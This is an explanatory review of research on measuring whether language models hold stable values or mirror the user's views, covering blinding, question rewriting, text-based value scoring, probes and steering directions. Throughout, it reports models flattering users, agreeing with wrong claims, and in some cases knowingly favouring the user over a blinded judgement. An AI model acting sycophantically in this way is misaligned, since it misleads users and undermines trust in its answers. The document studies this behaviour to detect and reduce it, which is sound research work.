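Instructions to disregard the user's identity did not make the models impartial. Qwen's difference stayed above 11 under all of them. GPT-4.1's difference shrank but remained significant when it was told to ignore which side was the user's or to imagine not knowing. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic produced a difference of −5.94, meaning it favoured the other party. An auditor who added this instruction could introduce the opposite bias and mistake it for independence.

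The experiments on race and gender show more directly how poorly the models estimated what they would decide without knowing these details. When GPT-4.1 knew a person's race and gender, its answers about loans and promotions differed by an average of 3.85 from those it gave without that information. When it had to estimate what it would have decided without knowing them, the difference grew to 9.24. Having the model work from a rewritten version without those details also failed, because the original was still in the session.

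Actual blinding worked better. Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side", put the dispute to a fresh copy of the model, and showed the copy's answer to the original model. GPT-4.1 followed that answer in 79% of cases, but more often when the answer favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). The researchers describe the cases where it didn't follow the answer as knowing sycophancy. The imbalance shows that the "my side" label still had an effect, but the label could have biased the second judgement in the same way as the first, without a deliberate choice.

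When a blinded copy of the model answers a question about values without the information about the asker, it is answering a default prompt. Comparing its answer with the original can show how much that information changed the result, but not what the model would say without any implied asker. The comparison also works only if the researcher can remove the information completely, which is difficult when the user's vocabulary makes their politics evident.

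### Turning a statement into a question

Users sometimes state a view in their message. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) compared questions with matching statements, such as asking whether soft pasta is worse than al dente and asserting that it is. They rewrote 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships and health in 11 ways, and two graders scored the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy.

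Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while answers to the matching assertions scored about 24% of the scale higher. Sycophancy was higher for beliefs than for plain statements, and highest for convictions. It was also higher when the wording was "I believe" rather than "the user believes".

Rewriting an assertion as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than instructing the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when another model did the rewriting and the answering model saw only the question. This fits Christian and Mazor's results, since a model that rewrites the assertion itself still has the original in its session.

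The scores do not show that a question reveals a stable value. They measure flattery and validation as well as agreement, and a question gives the model less to flatter or agree with, so part of the improvement comes from the scoring. A model might also take the same position in response to a statement and a question but express it more warmly in one case. To use the method on values, researchers would have to compare the positions themselves. They would also need to ask both whether freedom matters more than tradition and whether tradition matters more than freedom, because a question can keep the slant of the statement it replaced. Rewriting also leaves other cues about the user in place, such as a stored profile.

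### Inferring values from free text

Researchers can infer a model's values from what it writes instead of asking about them directly. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, used a language model to break text into short statements that each express a view, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights. A second model, trained for this task, judged whether each statement was relevant to a given value and whether it supported or opposed that value. A relevant statement's score was the probability of support minus the probability of opposition, and the value's score was the average of these scores.

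For example, a statement with a 0.85 probability of supporting tradition and a 0.05 probability of opposing it might score 0.80, the difference between the two. If a second statement scores −0.20, the text's score for tradition is the average, 0.30. On 200 test statements, the scoring model was 90.0% accurate on relevance and 91.5% accurate on direction.

In tests on 17 models, pairs of values that should go together had an average correlation of 0.57 with this method and 0.21 with questionnaires. The scores also predicted with 85.6% accuracy which models were safer, compared with 56.7% for questionnaires. But both advantages may come partly from the method itself. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring model learned how values are related, so it could impose the expected pattern on whatever it reads. For the safety test, they measured values in replies to prompts from the same collection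 that supplied the safety scores, an overlap that the questionnaires did not have.

A follow-up paper, *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also replaced Schwartz's list of values with one derived from text that models had written. It groups the new values into social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality, and reports that these predict safety better than Schwartz's values do. The groups come from correlations across 693 "subjects", which were 33 models given 21 prompts each. The prompts were meant to steer the models towards particular values, so the correlations may reflect how models play different characters as much as how the models differ.

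Free text doesn't remove mirroring, because the model is still replying to a user, and a reply that praises tradition to a traditional user will score as supporting tradition. The method helps separate mirrored from stable values when researchers apply it to replies to users with opposing views and calculate S and M from the scores.

### Requiring ratings, choices and text to agree

A stable value should also appear in more than one kind of answer, which is the reasoning behind Campbell and Fiske's matrix. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) presented 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open models, 15 of them base models. For each situation, the model rated possible responses separately, chose between them in both orders, and wrote its own response. The paper specifies in advance how much usable data and consistency it requires before reporting that the results agree.

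| Comparison | Configurations with usable data | Met all requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings predict choices | 17 | 10 |
| Model later prefers its own written answer | 24 | 17 |
| Same value profile in ratings and choices | 17 | 0 |
| Same value profile in ratings and free text | 18 | 0 |
| Same value profile in choices and free text | 23 | 0 |

In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The value profiles from ratings and choices had a median rank correlation of 0.73, while the profiles from free text agreed less well with both, at 0.43 with ratings and 0.50 with choices. For GLM-4.7, for instance, the top value was stimulation in ratings, self-direction in choices and security in free text, so an average of the three profiles would not describe any of them accurately.

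The zeros mean that too few answers had a usable value score, not that the profiles were unrelated. The main scoring method, which used the scoring model from Ye, Xie and colleagues, found no value in nearly half of the written answers, while another scorer found several values in almost every answer. Human annotators agreed only moderately, so it isn't clear what a perfect scorer would find.

The model strongly preferred its own answer, even when the order was reversed. But it often did so even when that answer expressed different values from its ratings, so the preference may be due more to the answer's familiar style, or to its being better than the prepared alternatives, than to values.

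Chetvergov and colleagues' requirements can detect a value profile that appears in only one format, but not mirroring, because the asker never changed and all three kinds of answer could reflect the same implied asker. Applying the requirements separately for each of two opposed askers would make mirroring detectable.

### A protocol

Each of these designs rules out a different explanation for a model's answer, so researchers have to combine them before calling a value stable.

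1. Name the value, the competing value and the range of askers and situations the claim covers. Set the thresholds before collecting answers.
2. Write several equivalent questions, vary the order of the options, and balance statements so that agreement does not always favour the same value. Allow the model to decline, and report how often it does so for each asker.
3. Write opposed asker cues at mild and strong levels. Use group identity and stated opinion separately, and include a default prompt and several ordinary askers. Check that the model has read the cues.
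4. Run every combination in new sessions, with enough repeats to estimate random variation.
5. Calculate S, M and D for each question in percentages and in log-odds. Split the variance for each pair of competing values, and report the asker's share by itself.
6. Repeat the comparison with concrete choices and free text, again in new sessions and with the same opposed askers. Check a sample of the free-text scores by hand and with a second scorer.
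7. To claim that the model knows its own value, and doesn't merely have it, add questions about AI systems in general as a control.

The results then permit different conclusions.

| Pattern | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| S clearly favours one value, M is near zero, and choices and text agree | The value is stable over the range tested |
| M is large, but the same value comes first with every asker | The model has a priority whose strength depends on the asker |
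| The order reverses with the asker | The model mirrors on this question, and S alone is not evidence of a priority |
| M is near zero in ratings but large in choices | The statement is stable, but the value is not |
| S is near the middle and M is near zero | The model may be indifferent or evasive, or may not have processed the cues |
| Answers move away from the asker | The model reacts against the cue, so its answers are not independent of the asker |
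| D is large | The default prompt may imply an asker, or the cues may be unequal |
| The only asker already agrees with the answer | Nothing about whether the value is stable or mirrored |

A model whose answers reverse can still have a stable disposition to adapt to the asker. It does if M is about −30 points on both halves of the questions, and remains so with new wordings and months later. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest describing political bias as a "response profile" across askers instead of a single position. A developer could use this profile to predict that the model in the example would give Democratic-leaning answers on about 89% of questions from progressive users and 28% from conservative ones. The profile needs separate values of M for group identity and stated opinion.

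## Looking for mirroring in a model's internal activations

Comparing a model's answers to users with opposing views shows how far the answers move, but not what the model would answer if the user's views had no influence. Researchers with access to the model's internal activations can look for the part of the computation that produces agreement with the user. If they find it, they can weaken it and see which answers change.

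### Activations, probes and steering

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model often used in this research, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, usually by adding or subtracting a multiple of a direction at one layer. A probe can show that the activations contain some information, and steering tests whether changing that information affects the answer.

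The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. This invented example represents each answer with two numbers instead of thousands.

| Answer | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | (4, 5) | 17 |
| Sycophantic | (6, 5) | 23 |
| Not sycophantic | (1, 4) | 7 |
| Not sycophantic | (3, 4) | 13 |

The sycophantic answers average (5, 5) and the others (2, 4), so the direction is (5, 5) − (2, 4) = (3, 1). An answer's score is three times its first number plus its second, and a threshold of 15 separates the two groups.

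Subtracting (3, 1) from the average sycophantic answer, (5, 5), gives (2, 4), the average of the other group. A researcher can also remove the direction completely. The point (5, 5) scores 20, and 20 / (3² + 1²) = 2, so it contains the direction twice. Subtracting 2 × (3, 1) leaves (−1, 3). The other average, (2, 4), contains the direction once, and removing it also leaves (−1, 3), so the two averages no longer differ.

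Two measures recur in this work. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic answer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated the search for directions that correspond to traits, which they called persona vectors. The method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. It generates responses with and without the trait and subtracts the average activations of one set from those of the other. Developers can then use the resulting direction to monitor the trait or suppress it without retraining the model. Sycophancy was one of the traits studied, and the method found a single direction for it.

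### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

A single direction would be a poor tool for finding mirroring if it also represented honest agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* tested this with arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts. The user's claim was either true or false, and the answer either praised the user or didn't. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim, so they counted agreement with a false claim as sycophantic and agreement with a true one as genuine.

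In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the main model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout. The researchers found similar geometry in four other models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

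Steering along these directions also changed the models' behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest effect on either of the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Steering was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9. Removing one behaviour's directions in the later layers made that behaviour undetectable but left the other two detectable.

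In harder multi-turn conversations, steering towards sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give way only 0.26 turns earlier, on a scale of five.

These experiments are good evidence that models can process two kinds of agreement differently even when the replies look alike. But in the main data, sycophantic agreement was always with a wrong answer and genuine agreement always with a right one. The difference in the later layers may therefore reflect whether the model computes the answer as true or false, rather than whether it agrees out of conviction or deference. That signal would still help with arithmetic, but it would be of little use for a question about freedom and tradition, which has no correct answer to contradict.

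In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divided sycophancy by its supposed motive. They presented 948 situations involving social pressure to Gemma-2-9B, with instructions to be warm, to seek approval through flattery, or to avoid conflict. A probe on the model's activations separated the three modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while a language model that saw only the replies classified them with 57.8% accuracy.

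Perfect separation is less surprising because the instructions differed, so a probe could detect which instruction the model had read. A probe still reached 96.7% when there were no instructions and only the kind of pressure varied. Jain and colleagues accept that it may have picked up regularities in the situations' wording. Their evidence is stronger for the claim that different contexts produce different internal patterns than for the claim that there are three motives.

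### Where the user's opinion takes effect

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) traced through the network's layers how a user's opinion changes a model's answer. They gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions, with or without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The answer the user suggested was always wrong, and the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

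To see where the answer changed, the researchers applied the model's final step, which turns activations into token probabilities, to each earlier layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer led clearly in the first ten layers. The right answer then pulled ahead if the user had given no opinion, but if the user had given one, the user's answer began to rise at about layer 16 and dominated from about layer 19. In that case the right answer never had a strong lead, so the word "overridden" is slightly misleading.

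Wang and colleagues also copied activations between two versions of a prompt, one with an opinion and one without. Copying activations from the version without the opinion into the version with it reduced sycophancy, and the reverse swap produced it. But in Llama they did this at layer 32, the last layer, so the swap comes close to exchanging the answers themselves and is only weak evidence of where the opinion takes effect.

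Models agreed an average of 13.6% more when the opinion was the user's ("I believe") than when it was someone else's ("They believe"), which suggests that it matters whose opinion it is. But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models frequently shift towards a claim whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's belief. Some apparent deference may therefore be a general tendency to give too much weight to whatever the prompt asserts.

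### From facts to opinions and values

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether findings about facts carry over to opinions. In their conversations, the user pushed back after the assistant either corrected a false claim or stayed neutral about an opinion. The researchers trained a probe on one kind of sycophancy and tested it on the other.

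In Gemma-3-12B, the probe trained on facts detected opinion sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.91, almost as well as one trained on opinions (0.93). In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on facts scored only 0.61, while the one trained on opinions scored 0.92. The steering directions for facts and opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Researchers therefore have to check in each model whether a direction learned from factual questions can be used on values.

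Researchers can also build a direction directly from opinions. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) built one from about 2,000 pairs of answers to users with stated views on politics and language-processing research. On separate philosophical questions, Gemma 2 27B sided with the user about 60% of the time, and suppressing the direction reduced this by 8.9 percentage points.

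Existing directions for playing a sceptic, a judge or a devil's advocate worked nearly as well on average, even though they were almost at right angles to the sycophancy direction. The sceptic direction reduced agreement by 9.6 points. Many different changes can evidently make a model less agreeable, so reducing agreement does not show that the researcher has found the process that normally causes mirroring.

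The work closest to values is *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025). For each of Schwartz's ten values, Han, Lim and colleagues gave the model no instruction about values and compared replies that expressed the value with replies that didn't, which gave them an "intrinsic" direction. They then repeated the comparison with an instruction to prioritise that value, which gave them a "prompted" direction.

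Adding the intrinsic directions to Qwen2.5-7B raised its ratings on the Portrait Values Questionnaire by an average of 1.86 points on the six-point scale, and adding the prompted directions raised them by 2.44. After the researchers removed the overlap between the two kinds, the intrinsic directions raised the ratings by only 0.23 points and the prompted ones by 1.31. What remained of the prompted directions was also similar across values, which the researchers link to a general tendency to follow instructions.

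Directions in a model's activations can change its answers to a values questionnaire. But "intrinsic" means only that no instruction named the value. The model was replying to real users' messages, and a reply that echoed a user's love of tradition would have counted as expressing tradition. An intrinsic direction could therefore contain a good deal of mirroring.

### An experiment with opposed askers

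These tools allow a more direct test of mirrored values. A researcher would first learn a sycophancy direction from opinions on topics outside the values questionnaire. The model would then answer the questionnaire for two askers with opposing views and under a default prompt, once normally and once with the direction suppressed. If an answer normally differs between the askers but stops differing under suppression, it was probably mirrored. If it stays the same in every condition, it may reflect a stable value.

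The result under the default prompt could be the most informative. In the earlier example with a progressive and a conservative asker, two explanations fitted the results equally well. Either the model's lean was 58.5% and the default prompt implied a left-leaning asker, or its lean was 73% and the default prompt was neutral. If suppression removed all mirroring and nothing else, the results for both askers and the default prompt should all be near 58.5% in the first case and near 73% in the second.

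Nobody seems to have published this experiment with a values questionnaire and stated asker identities. Buchan came closest, steering Llama-3-8B while users took opposite sides on topics such as cats and dogs. The steering direction came from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing answers. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, steering cut agreement by 89%, from 93% to about 10%. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

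This looks like a large reduction in mirroring, but less agreement is not the same as independence. Before steering, the mirroring measure M was 43 points towards the asker on these topics. If "no" to one side counts as support for the other, the model afterwards sided with cats about 10% of the time with cat lovers and 90% with dog lovers, which puts M at about 40 points away from the asker. The answers still depend on who asks, and a study that counted only agreement would have missed it. (A "no" might also mean that neither animal is better, in which case the reversal is smaller.)

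The ethics of zoos was an exception to the pattern in Buchan's results. The model agreed with both sides, in 73% and 87% of answers, but steering had an effect of only 24%, compared with a predicted 72%. Buchan suggests that a trained value may look like sycophancy from outside. This is only one topic, but it is closer to a moral value than a preference for cats is.

### What suppression could get wrong

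A probe learns whatever separates the examples in its training data, regardless of what the researcher calls it. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, it separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.715 for a simple difference between averages.

Removing this direction during a questionnaire to prevent mirroring could also change the model's own position, because the direction affects what the model writes about politics as well as its response to the asker. Pushing it left or right reversed the model's position on public health insurance and sometimes made it invent quotations from real politicians. Even after the direction was removed, some completions had a clear political lean.

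A direction that seems to track sycophancy may be an artifact of having too few examples. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicted whether a model would give up a correct answer under pressure. In a pilot with 52 examples, they found one with an AUROC of 0.81, but on questions that weren't used to compute it, the AUROC was 0.53, where chance is 0.5. With 1,536 numbers per token and so few examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups. Their full samples did little better, at 0.58 and 0.55, although the same method perfectly detected whether the user had pushed back. Larger models may differ, but any sycophancy direction needs to work on held-out questions before a researcher suppresses it.

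A direction learned from one kind of cue may also fail to capture mirroring triggered by another. Fu and colleagues found that a model's sensitivity to a user's stated opinion does not necessarily predict its sensitivity to the user's political group. Suppressing a direction learned from opinions might not reduce the effect of the phrase "As a conservative Republican", and the remaining differences in the model's answers would still be mirroring.

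If suppression leaves the answers unchanged, that does not prove they are stable either. Jain and colleagues reproduced most of the corresponding behaviour by adding the directions for warmth and flattery to a neutral run. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run changed the output by less than 7%, because the model had other ways to produce the behaviour. In the proposed experiment, a mirrored value could persist after suppression for the same reason and be mistaken for a stable one.

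Steering can damage a model in a way that looks like reduced sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues found that steering too strongly made Qwen 3 32B repeat phrases in a loop. On their two-option test, a model that ignored the question would side with the user about half the time, just as an independent model would. Even at moderate strength, steering in random directions reduced Qwen's agreement on average, so part of the effect may have come from the disturbance itself rather than the chosen direction. Han and colleagues limited the damage by choosing a strength that lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by less than 5 points, but a loss of that size could still affect subtle answers about values.

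The proposed experiment therefore needs random directions of the same strength, factual questions with known answers, and a check that the model can still describe the user. It should also include a view attributed to a third party, to distinguish deferring to the user from responding to any claim in the prompt. Introspection experiments would face similar problems, since they also alter activations and then rely on the model's answers.

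Most auditors could not run this test on the assistants they want to assess. An app or ordinary API gives them text and sometimes token probabilities, but doesn't let them read or change activations. The experiments above that read or changed activations all used open models, mostly with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the test or give an outside researcher access to the model's internals.
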